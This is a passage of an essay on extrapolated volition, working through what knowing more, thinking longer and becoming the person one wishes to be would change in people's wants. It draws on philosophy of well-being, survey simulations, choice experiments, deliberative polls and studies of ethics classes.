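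Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is meant to change ends directly. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter critical of his theory, describes the therapy as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic associations from childhood, which people learn when two things occur together and then extend to anything similar. For example, a girl bitten by a terrier may grow up disliking all dogs. As an adult, she knows that her neighbour's old Labrador is harmless, so she has no false belief to correct. Dwelling on that fact every day might still gradually end her dislike.

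The chapter objects that this procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones as Brandt intended. The difference matters in the woman's case because, although a true and relevant fact is changing her mind, much of the effect comes from repetition. If she instead spent each morning vividly imagining how dogs injure people, she could become more frightened than before without believing anything false. Giving her all the facts would keep her from being shown only one side, but someone would still have to decide how often and how vividly to present each fact.

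Information can also make a change reasonable without requiring it. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion. Given everything he knows, converting is reasonable, but not converting would have been equally reasonable. In Yudkowsky's terms, this adds spread, because two copies of the same person with the same knowledge could come to want very different lives. No further fact would show which of them is the person's true extrapolation.

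How much new knowledge changes what someone wants depends on how many things they want as a means to something else, based on their beliefs about the world. Political opinions are a useful test case because people usually support a policy for what they think it will do.

### Estimating informed opinions from surveys

Some political scientists equate people's interests with their "enlightened preferences". *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of these as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including what they would know after living out the consequences of each choice. Since nobody can interview people with perfect information, researchers compare survey respondents who know a lot about politics with similar respondents who know little, and use the difference to estimate what everyone would think if they all knew a lot.

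The method has three steps. First, a survey records people's opinions, their demographics, such as age and income, and their scores on a set of factual questions about politics. Next, the researchers fit a statistical model that predicts opinions from knowledge, demographics and the interactions between them. The interactions allow knowledge to affect groups differently. For example, learning more might make rich people less favourable to a tax and poor people more favourable. Finally, the researchers set everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, keep their demographics the same, and recalculate the predicted opinions.

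Here is an invented example. A town is deciding whether to build a reservoir, and half its residents rent their homes while the other half own them. Let K be a resident's knowledge score, from 0 to 1, and let H be 1 for homeowners and 0 for renters. Suppose that the fitted model is:

chance of supporting the reservoir = 0.40 + 0.30K + 0.10H − 0.50KH

The last term is the interaction. It is zero for renters, so more knowledge raises their support. For homeowners, it outweighs the 0.30K term, so more knowledge lowers their support. The average knowledge score is 0.4 for renters and 0.7 for homeowners.

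| Group | Support now | Support if everyone scored 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 52% | 70% | +18 points |
| Homeowners | 36% | 30% | −6 points |
| Whole town | 44% | 50% | +6 points |

(Researchers usually fit a curve that keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, but the steps are the same.)

The town's opinion moves by only six points because the changes among renters and homeowners partly cancel out. At least 18% of renters and 6% of homeowners must have changed their answers, which is 12% of the town. The true share could be much higher, since people within each group could also switch in opposite directions. A small shift in public opinion is therefore compatible with large changes in what individuals want. If no renter who supports the reservoir would turn against it, three in eight of the renters who now oppose it would come to support it, but the model cannot identify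 which ones from the survey.

Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied this kind of simulation to policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. Althaus concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in a society, because people know little about politics on average and some groups know much less than others. In the simulations, being well informed made the public more conservative on some issues and more progressive on others.

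Some of the difference between informed and uninformed answers may come from guessing rather than from a change in what people want. According to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, poorly informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly when they do give an opinion. Suppose everyone in a group would oppose a policy if they understood the question, but half of them answer by guessing. About 25% of the group will appear to support the policy. Simulating full knowledge would remove that support, and it would look as though a quarter of the group had changed their minds when they had never held a view. The same paper finds that polls can overstate the amount of economically conservative opinion because well-informed people also tend to be affluent.

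The method's main weakness is that nobody assigns knowledge to people at random. Renters in the invented town might score well because they go to council meetings, and they might go because they already want a reservoir. In that case, the model would produce the same table even if the facts had no effect on anyone's opinion. Researchers can adjust for income, education and other things they have measured, but probably not for everything that makes a person both curious about politics and inclined to a particular view. They still have to assume that the other renters would agree with the well-informed ones after learning the same facts.

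Researchers could remove this problem by telling a randomly chosen half of the renters how much the reservoir would cost and comparing the two halves, but this would answer a much narrower question. A person who hears one figure from a stranger may doubt it, forget it, or think it irrelevant. The survey models are meant to estimate the effect of knowing as much as the best-informed citizens, who may have followed politics for decades. Even if the figure changed nobody's mind, years of learning might. The simulations are therefore better evidence that knowledge and political wants are connected than of how far any one person's wants would change.

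### Whether one self could know every life

A person can learn the facts about a reservoir from a report, but it is less clear that they could learn what a different life would be like by reading about it. Largely for this reason, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable. He argued that a person has to experience some lives in order to judge them, and that experiencing one can make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, to compare all the first kisses a person could have had, the informed self would need to experience each of them, but after several it could no longer experience one as somebody who had never kissed anyone.

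Sobel considers whether amnesia could help. The informed self would forget each life before living the next, so that none influenced another, and recover all its memories at the end. But remembering a quiet life on a farm alongside thousands of other lives may be very different from living it, so the self may still misjudge it. The process might also drive the self insane. One could specify that it stays sane, but any self that could do so might be too different from the original person to speak for them.

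Connie Rosati raises a similar problem about the informed self's character. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes, but living either of these lives develops some sensibilities and suppresses others, and appreciating each takes a certain sort of person. Rosati argues that a self able to fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own from which to prefer one.

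Norlin does not think Rosati has proved that a fully informed self is impossible. He adds that her objection applies only if "full information" means everything there is to know. It could instead mean everything the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept a theory that defined it that way.

gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument with a survey of replies to it, makes a related point. Sobel's conclusion depends on the premise that the informed self must never be wrong. Without it, a self with patchy memories and incomplete experience can still give good advice. Stephen Campbell, one of the philosophers in the survey, would have the informed self compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, which is how people manage with ice cream. Another, Anton Tupa, thinks that it could judge a life from facts about it without taking up the point of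 view of the person living it. A reader commenting on the survey suggests that some pairs of lives may have no ranking at all, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

These replies don't provide a complete ranking of every possible life, but people rarely need one. A woman deciding whether to retrain as a nurse needs to know about the hours, the pay, the patients and how she would cope with the work. She can learn most of this from nurses and from a few weeks on a ward. But someone must decide which facts and experiences she needs, and two reasonable selections could lead her to different careers.

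Yudkowsky questions whether living a life always gives a person better evidence about it. As his heroin example showed, an experience can create a desire strong enough to distort the person's judgement. In his comments under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he says he would prefer an extrapolation in which a person's current values judge the experiences they might have, including the experience of satisfying new desires. He admits that this mostly moves the problem elsewhere, because the extrapolation would still have to care about the person's future selves without simply adopting their impulses. It would also favour present tastes, so it might rate parenthood low for someone who finds babies dull, even if he would love his own child and be glad to.

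The co-authored post by crazy88 proposes a parliament instead. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and appoint some of them to vote and trade with one another over what the person should do. No version would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia. The parliament also deals with another of Sobel's objections, that a person has a different informed self at each moment of life and these selves may give conflicting advice.

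But no member has lived all the lives, so each may overrate or underrate its own. If most paths led to insanity, choosing members at random could produce what the post calls "a vote by the mad". The AI might also have moral obligations to any simulations detailed enough to vote sensibly. One reader asks why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept voting as the final way to weigh one person's welfare against another's. A parliament can always produce a decision, but the decision may hide how much the members disagree. If 51 of a man's 100 informed selves want him to move to Australia, the most important thing he could learn from the vote is that information does not settle whether he should go.

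### An adviser who pities the person

Sobel also worries that an informed self who had experienced far better lives might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. It might see an ordinary life the way people would see their own life after an accident that left them with severe mental damage. Its judgement would reflect how far the person fell short of the informed self, and could be badly wrong about whether the life was worth living. According to crazy88 and the co-author, the parliament probably does not remove this danger.

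Yudkowsky traces the problem to the known human tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from one's current position. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. An informed self would therefore see ordinary life as an enormous loss, although an ordinary person does not experience it that way. Judging from a moving starting point also leads people into circular preferences, so Yudkowsky expects that any extrapolation would have to replace these judgements with consistent ones about outcomes. The informed self would also have an accurate model of the actual person, and could see that small improvements would delight them.

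Another commenter argues that a superior self would not recommend death, because it could recommend raising the person to its own level. The process that produced that self could presumably be repeated on the original person. This would spare the person's life but might not respect their wishes any better. Someone who likes his life and asks for help with his knee could reasonably refuse to become a different kind of being, perhaps one with a galaxy-sized mind.

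### Whether the person would care about the advice

A person might not care what their informed self advises, even if that self is coherent, sane and free of pity. Norlin illustrates this objection, which comes from Rosati, with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and it might then want her to stop. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him who loves chocolate would. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care about such advice.

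Sobel points out that people often welcome advice based on what they would like if they knew more. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. But these are easy cases, because the visitor already has the palate to enjoy the meal. The tactless woman would have to acquire a capacity she lacks before she could appreciate what her informed self knows.

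Sarch (2010) rejects the principle behind Rosati's objection, that something can be good for a person only if they can care about it. He examines five arguments she gives for it and finds that none succeeds. Even if he is right, this helps more with defining what is good for the woman than with finding out what she wants, because kindness could be good for her without being part of her volition.

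Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives and so ignore their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that these ideals can be among a person's motives. If the tactless woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, her informed self can appeal to that wish, even if it is too weak to stop her tonight.

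Shemmer asks what standard the informed self should use when it gives advice. An informed self with a refined palate might love expensive wine but realise that the actual person would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. Advising people to want only what they would enjoy, though it seems sensible, relies on an idea of what is good for them, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent is circular in the same way, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. The circularity matters less for an AI that is not trying to define anyone's good, but somebody must still tell it what its simulated adviser should aim at.

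Shemmer suggests that, at a minimum, someone the person reasonably trusts must in principle be able to see that the reasons for the advice justify it, even if the person can't follow those reasons. Lonnie's case meets this requirement easily, because any doctor could see why he should drink water. But if his informed self had converted to a religion and wanted him to convert too, a trusted friend could study all the same facts and still see no reason why Lonnie should.

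## Thinking longer: what deliberation changes and what it leaves alone

Two people who know the same facts can still disagree about what to do, and one person can change their mind over a few months without learning any new facts. In his formula, Yudkowsky therefore counts thinking longer or faster as a separate improvement from knowing more.

Sometimes a person who thinks longer only finds a better means to the same goal, such as a simpler way to reach a banana. Their extrapolated volition then differs little from what they want now.

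Thinking can also expose a contradiction. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She holds a ticket to New York and will pay $20 to exchange any ticket for one she likes better. She pays to switch to Los Angeles, then to San Francisco, then to New York, and ends up with her original ticket and $60 less. Once she notices this, she will probably want a consistent order. Reversing any one of her three preferences would give her one, but each reversal puts a different city at the top. She therefore needs some basis other than consistency for choosing which to reverse, such as how strongly she feels about each comparison.

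Moral arguments often work the same way, including a famous one by the philosopher Peter Singer. A man believes it would be wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save his expensive suit. He also believes he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to a charity that would save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three beliefs are inconsistent. If he gives up the second, he will stop buying suits and start donating. If he gives up the third instead, he will conclude that there must be some difference he hasn't managed to describe, and his spending won't change. The same argument could therefore transform one person's wants and leave another's unchanged, depending on which belief each holds least firmly.

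### Breaking one's own rules

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage described catching himself in a contradiction of this kind. The French economist Maurice Allais had devised two pairs of gambles. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because Gamble 1 would make him rich for certain. He preferred Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because the chance of winning was almost the same and the prize was five times as large. Then he imagined each gamble as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

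| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles, so they give no reason to prefer either. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2. So anyone who ignores the tickets that make no difference and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Savage reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. Allais understood this reasoning but still thought the original pair of choices was reasonable.

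In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people react as Savage did. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw general rules for choosing between lotteries, and could let a rule make a choice for them or choose for themselves. They then chose between actual lotteries, with prizes of up to $30, designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each case in which they had broken a rule they had picked, and let them change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine how much money they took home.

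In one example from the paper, a participant is offered a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6, or a 20% chance of $7, and picks the $10 lottery. When the $7 lottery is removed, the participant switches to the $6 lottery. This breaks the rule that removing an option someone didn't choose should not change their choice.

On average, about 85% of participants picked each rule, but they broke the rules they had picked in 30% of cases and the rules they had rejected in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the 468 conflicts between a participant's lottery choices and a rule they had picked, participants changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time, and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time.

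| Rule | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an unwanted option | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change to the part that both lotteries share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| If A beats B, it still does after mixing both with C | 34% | 16% | 47% |
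| Pick the lottery with better chances of a larger prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

(The rows do not add up to 100% because participants sometimes did both or made a change that still broke the rule.)

People who revised anything usually sided with the rule, as Savage had. But they were far less willing to side with the last two rules in the table, even though the last one was the most popular at the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether participants rejected what these rules required in practice or just failed to see why their choices broke them. Tiredness probably played some part. In a version that charged participants $1 for turning down a rule, they faced more conflicts, and they left 33% of the first ones unresolved but 65% of the last ones. An extrapolated person who never got tired might have resolved many of the conflicts that participants left unresolved.

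Participants might also have been trying to please the researchers. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck included rules that were the opposite of the sensible ones, such as "if A beats B and B beats C, pick C over A". Only about one in ten participants picked any given one of these. When their choices conflicted with such a rule, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%. So people were not simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen, though a few seem willing to change their choices to fit even a silly one. In a shorter online version, people who did worse on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule, which could reflect deference as easily as insight.

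Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people that focused on the rule about unwanted options. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of them, the rule about unwanted options and the rule against circular preferences. They suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. That doesn't easily explain why "make the same choice each time" failed their test, since the rule is simple and participants had fixed 79% of their violations of it. The original experiment produced only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, which may have been too few for a comparison.

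### Asking the same question twice

People may change an answer just because someone asks them to look at it again. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) measured how often this happens. The study gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and described the same investments in several ways. One option attracted 25% of the students under one description and 43% under another, although the possible amounts and their probabilities were identical.

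The researchers then showed students pairs of their answers and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. In about half the pairs, the student had already chosen consistently. The 237 students who attended two sessions revised inconsistent answers to make them consistent 46.0% of the time but changed consistent answers only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider explains very little of the change. They also resolved 73% of their circular preferences.

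The new answers may not have been closer to what the students wanted, because a student who sees that two of her answers clash may change one just to look consistent. Of the reasons students gave for revising, 46% were that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Hardly any students said they had chosen what the experimenters seemed to want, although few people would admit to that. When students kept their inconsistent answers, they most often said that the two situations really were different.

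Benjamin and colleagues had a better test, because the students returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. If the students had made their answers consistent by changing them at random, their revised answers should have matched across the two sessions no more often than their original ones. But 68.1% of answers matched before reconsideration and 72.2% matched afterwards. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Reconsidering does seem to have moved the students slightly closer to preferences of their own, but more than a fifth of their reconsidered answers still changed within a month.

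After reflection, the students chose only slightly riskier investments on average. In a statistical model that separates attitudes from errors, this shift came from fewer errors. The estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70%, with no systematic change in how much risk the students wanted. Thinking longer clarified what most of these students wanted but did not change it.

One apparent inconsistency did not shrink. Some students chose differently between the same two investments depending on whether they had already turned down a third, safe one. According to standard theory, the rejected option should not matter. This happened in 13.9% of the cases where it could have at the start, and in 14.2% at the end, after two sessions of reconsideration. Benjamin and colleagues think some people may really care about what they have given up. If so, an extrapolation that removed this pattern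 to make the person more consistent would remove something they want.

The improvements also largely wore off. In the first session, the average number of circular preferences fell from 1.1 per student to 0.1. When the students came back, it had risen to 0.8, and a second round of reconsideration brought it down to 0.2. Most of them faced new sums of money, so they couldn't repeat their corrected answers, and evidently they hadn't developed much of a habit of avoiding circular preferences. What a person would want with their reasoning fresh in mind can therefore differ from what they would want a month later.

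People respond less predictably to arguments about a rule than to seeing that they have broken it. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, reviewed by Benjamin and colleagues, participants read arguments for and against ignoring the tickets that make no difference. They rated the argument against as more compelling, yet most then chose between Allais's gambles as Savage would have recommended. In 2017, another researcher taught participants Savage's rule, a rival rule based on Allais's reasoning, and a third rule. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would have. Few experiments of this kind exist, and according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), both of the main recent approaches involve some "education" or "preaching".

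### A weekend of discussion

Most people care more about their political opinions, which they are used to defending, than about whether their choices between lotteries are consistent. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll for which 526 registered voters from across the United States met at a Dallas hotel in September 2019 for a long weekend of discussion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, studies and discusses the issues, and then answers the questionnaire again.

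Participants read briefing papers with arguments for and against 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

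On 26 of the proposals, large numbers of Democrats and Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and the parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of these. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports shifts of 40 percentage points among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals, and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed, so neither that month's news nor answering twice can explain shifts this large.

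The researchers combined answers on the 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and asked the participants about the same proposals again in July 2020.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
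| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Discussion moved people to the left on most issues and to the right on the economy, so the overall score changed less than views on immigration did. But by July 2020, about 72% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had about 85% of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Views on health care stayed close to where the weekend had left them, though this was also the first summer of the pandemic. Compared with the control group, participants appeared to show no lasting change in policy views. Their interest in politics did last. A year after the event, they still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

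Which set of answers comes closer to a participant's extrapolated volition depends on why the changes faded. Fishkin and colleagues expected people to revert as their memories faded and they went back to their usual friends and news sources. If a participant changed her mind for a good reason and then forgot the reason, she would probably change it again if reminded, so her answer at the end of the weekend would be the better guide. But if she changed her mind because she liked the people in her group and wanted to agree with them, her answer in July might better reflect her own view.

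To limit social pressure, the organisers kept the questionnaires confidential and did not ask the groups to reach a consensus. Participants could therefore disagree with their group without embarrassment, but they could still be influenced by people they had come to like. Fishkin and colleagues also note that in earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the discussion must have mattered. Suppose a man softens his views on deportation after a woman in his group tells him what it did to her family. He has received a fact, an argument and a personal appeal at once, and no questionnaire can measure how much each contributed. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated people to grow up together, so he would not have wanted to remove all of this influence.

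### A class on the ethics of meat

Changing an answer on a questionnaire is easier than giving up a burger, so Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, looked at what students bought for lunch. Their experiment involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The rest did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity.

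Two of the researchers, Singer and Cokelet, expected the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. A third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable difference. He knew that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but report eating it about as often.

Schwitzgebel turned out to be wrong. The researchers had receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among students who had studied meat ethics, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the charity group. This could mean that every student cut down slightly or that about one in seven meat eaters stopped buying meat. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

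It is less clear that the arguments were responsible. Every teaching assistant who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian, and some told their students so. Students could also watch an optional video with footage from factory farms. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used teaching assistants with varied diets and showed a film of this kind to only half of the students. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between those who saw the film and those who did not. Meat purchases fell again, from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, though this figure comes from only 113 students, and the film may have increased the effect.

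At the end of each class in the follow-up, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. According to Faunalytics' *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a summary of the experiment, the share ranged from zero in one class to 81% in another, and teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason. If every class had 20 students and differed only by chance, about 19 classes in 20 would have fallen between 17% and 61%. All the classes had read the same article, so something about the particular classroom probably mattered, perhaps a persuasive teaching assistant, a good discussion, or the sight of other people signing.

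As with the weekend in Dallas, nobody knows how long the change would have lasted without reminders. The first experiment suggested that it lasts at least several weeks, and the pandemic kept the researchers from following the second group for longer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned almost to the old level by the end of the academic year.

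Meat was also a favourable topic for finding an effect. The researchers picked it partly because they expected students' opinions about it to be unstable, and because most philosophers who write about it agree that eating less factory-farmed meat would be better. A class on abortion might have shifted students' views in both directions or not at all.

### From weeks to years

These experiments lasted between an hour and a few days, while the reflection Yudkowsky imagined takes years or decades. Fading makes it especially hard to extrapolate from one to the other. Suppose each weekend of discussion moves a woman's opinion one unit in the same direction, and four-fifths of her total shift so far disappears before the next weekend, ten months later. She will have moved 1 unit after the first weekend, 1.2 after the second and 1.24 after the third, and she will never get past 1.25 however many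 weekends she attends. If nothing faded, ten weekends would move her ten units.

Real people are more like the first case. An AI that simulated the woman's reasoning could keep every argument available to her, so her extrapolated opinion might end up much further from her present one than any experiment on forgetful people would suggest. But the tenth weekend is unlikely to persuade her as much as the first, because she would already have heard most of the arguments and had time to find replies to them. A student who reads Rachels on Monday may find a good objection by Friday, and we can't tell from the experiments what he would think after reading the next forty articles.

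Studies of professional ethicists are the nearest thing to evidence on what decades of moral reflection do. In a series of studies that Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on many behaviours, including giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists behaved no better, which suggests that reflection may do little to change what people do.

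The evidence reveals less about what these professors want. They weren't randomly assigned to ethics, and people who take up the subject may have been different to begin with. A philosopher who condemns eating meat but still eats it may also have a considered want that he fails to act on, like the phone users who went over the limits they would have chosen in advance. With more self-control, which Arbital includes in the extrapolation, he might stop eating meat. He might instead decide that he had never believed his own argument.

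Long reflection also doesn't reliably bring people who have heard the same arguments to the same conclusion. In 1979, Allais was still defending the choices that Savage had corrected in 1954. Both men had thought harder about those four gambles than almost anyone, and each could have explained the other's position. Savage trusted the rule over his first reaction to the gambles, while Allais did the opposite. Someone who finds the rule and the reaction equally convincing could think about the hundred tickets for a year and still not know which gamble they wanted.

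## Becoming the person one wishes to be

A person can know all the relevant facts, think about them for months, and still have motives they would rather not have. A man may accept that his brother deserved a promotion and go on envying him. Yudkowsky had motives like this in mind when he asked what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. This step of the extrapolation changes a person's motives directly.

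In Yudkowsky's example, Fred plans to kill Steve out of a hatred that he denies. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of a medium-distance extrapolation of Fred's volition, because Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less.

Fred's future horror alone would not justify this conclusion. If someone weakened a father's love for his daughter, he might stop wanting to pay for her schooling and even regret what he had already spent. That doesn't mean his volition is to keep the money, since almost any want would disappear if the feeling behind it became weak enough. Fred's case is different because he hopes to lose his hatred, while the father has no wish to lose his love.

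Fred hopes to become "a celestial being of pure energy" one day, but this is a myth among his people. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to stop hating would grow stronger even after he learned this. If Fred had wanted to stop hating only to earn a celestial body, he would probably lose interest on learning the truth, and the case against his plan would then depend on his belief that hatred never justifies killing.

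Another Fred might know that he hates Steve, think hatred an excellent reason to kill, and admire himself for it. Becoming more like the person he wishes to be would not change his mind. Yudkowsky says that he would refuse to murder Steve on anyone's behalf because his own ethics forbid it. This limits what Yudkowsky would do for Fred, but it doesn't show that Fred's volition excludes the killing.

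### Why a desire about a desire should count

Fred's hope is a second-order desire. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use two drug addicts to explain Harry Frankfurt's theory of such desires. One craves the drug and wishes he didn't. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, craves it just as much but has no opinion about his craving. The two may behave the same way, but removing unwanted motives would end only the first man's craving.

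A person can have a second-order desire without wanting to change what they do. Frankfurt also describes a man who wants to crave heroin because he is curious about what the craving is like, but who may not want to act on it. An extrapolation that gave him the craving and then inferred his wishes from his new desires would badly misrepresent him.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised what became the standard objection to Frankfurt's theory. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. The second want is still only a desire, so it just adds another competing desire to the conflict. He could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and not care which of them wins. A third-order desire to side with the second-order one would be open to the same objection, and so on without end.

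Frankfurt had anticipated this objection in 1971, replying that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment settles the matter at every higher level. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that identification depends on commitment rather than on the ordering of desires. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

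The objection also applies to extrapolated volition. Suppose a man hopes a colleague's presentation will go badly, and wishes he weren't so spiteful. The extrapolation deletes the hope and keeps the wish, though he has both. His views about how he should be extrapolated get even more power, because they determine what happens to all his other attitudes. He might trust a method of weighing his principles against his feelings, then learn that it would make him give up a friendship he treasures. He could reasonably take this as evidence against the method. If his views about method always outranked everything else he cares about, he could never correct them this way.

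Those views also can't guide an extrapolation when they conflict. Someone torn between becoming more ambitious and becoming more content may be equally torn about how to decide, and then telling them to use their preferred method won't help.

### Owning a desire and judging it good

One reply is that some desires never had a claim to be satisfied. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines being struck by a desire to kill his beloved son, which comes from nowhere and revolts him. Firing a pistol would satisfy the desire, but he thinks it would be preposterous to say that he therefore has even a weak reason to fire, outweighed by stronger ones. In his view, a desire only raises the question of whether to identify with it, which means accepting it as one's own and giving it some place among one's priorities. If a person rejects the desire, it gets no place, however strongly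 it continues to move him.

This answers the complaint about adding contenders, because the father's love does not have to outweigh the urge. The implications for Fred are less clear, because he has never admitted that he hates Steve and so has not had the chance to reject the hatred. Frankfurt thinks that people identify with most of what is in their minds by default, usually without noticing, so Fred may already count as having accepted his hatred. To exclude it, one has to ask what he would do if he saw it clearly, which is already an extrapolation.

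Frankfurt also found a way to stop the regress. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains that he came to require that a person be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning that they have no still higher-order aversion to it. Lacking an objection doesn't require another desire, so the series can end. But people can lack objections for poor reasons. Frankfurt accepts that someone can consent to his motives "in weary resignation". A man who has fought his temper for twenty years and given up could then count as identifying with it, although he might want to be rid of it again once rested.

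Watson proposed replacing the levels of desire with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing good in the injury, even apart from its consequences. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims he would describe in a calm moment, without deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life.

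On this view, people usually start by asking what is worth doing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. The spiteful man's wish to be kinder has authority because it comes from his judgement that spite is bad. A wish to enjoy fashionable music is also about a desire, but it would have no special authority if he saw nothing worthwhile in the music or in enjoying it.

Watson also notes that a desire can make a person think its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Fred's claim that Steve has to be stopped may be a judgement of this kind. If so, it would not count among his values, because it depends on his hatred and he is deceiving himself about why he makes it.

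However, a person's judgements of value should not always override what they care about. Suppose a woman thinks that being a doctor would be more valuable than playing in a band, but she loves the band and does not want to leave it. Frankfurt points out that people recognise many things as valuable without needing to care about them, and that something less valuable may matter more in a particular life. Making her more like the doctor she admires would not seem to help her become the person she wishes to be.

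This step would be more cautious if an extrapolation weakened a motive only when the person would both disown it on seeing it clearly and calmly judge it bad. The hatred behind Fred's plan probably meets both conditions. The woman's love of playing in the band meets neither, since she thinks medicine is better but doesn't regard that love as bad.

### When the wish for change is harmful or borrowed

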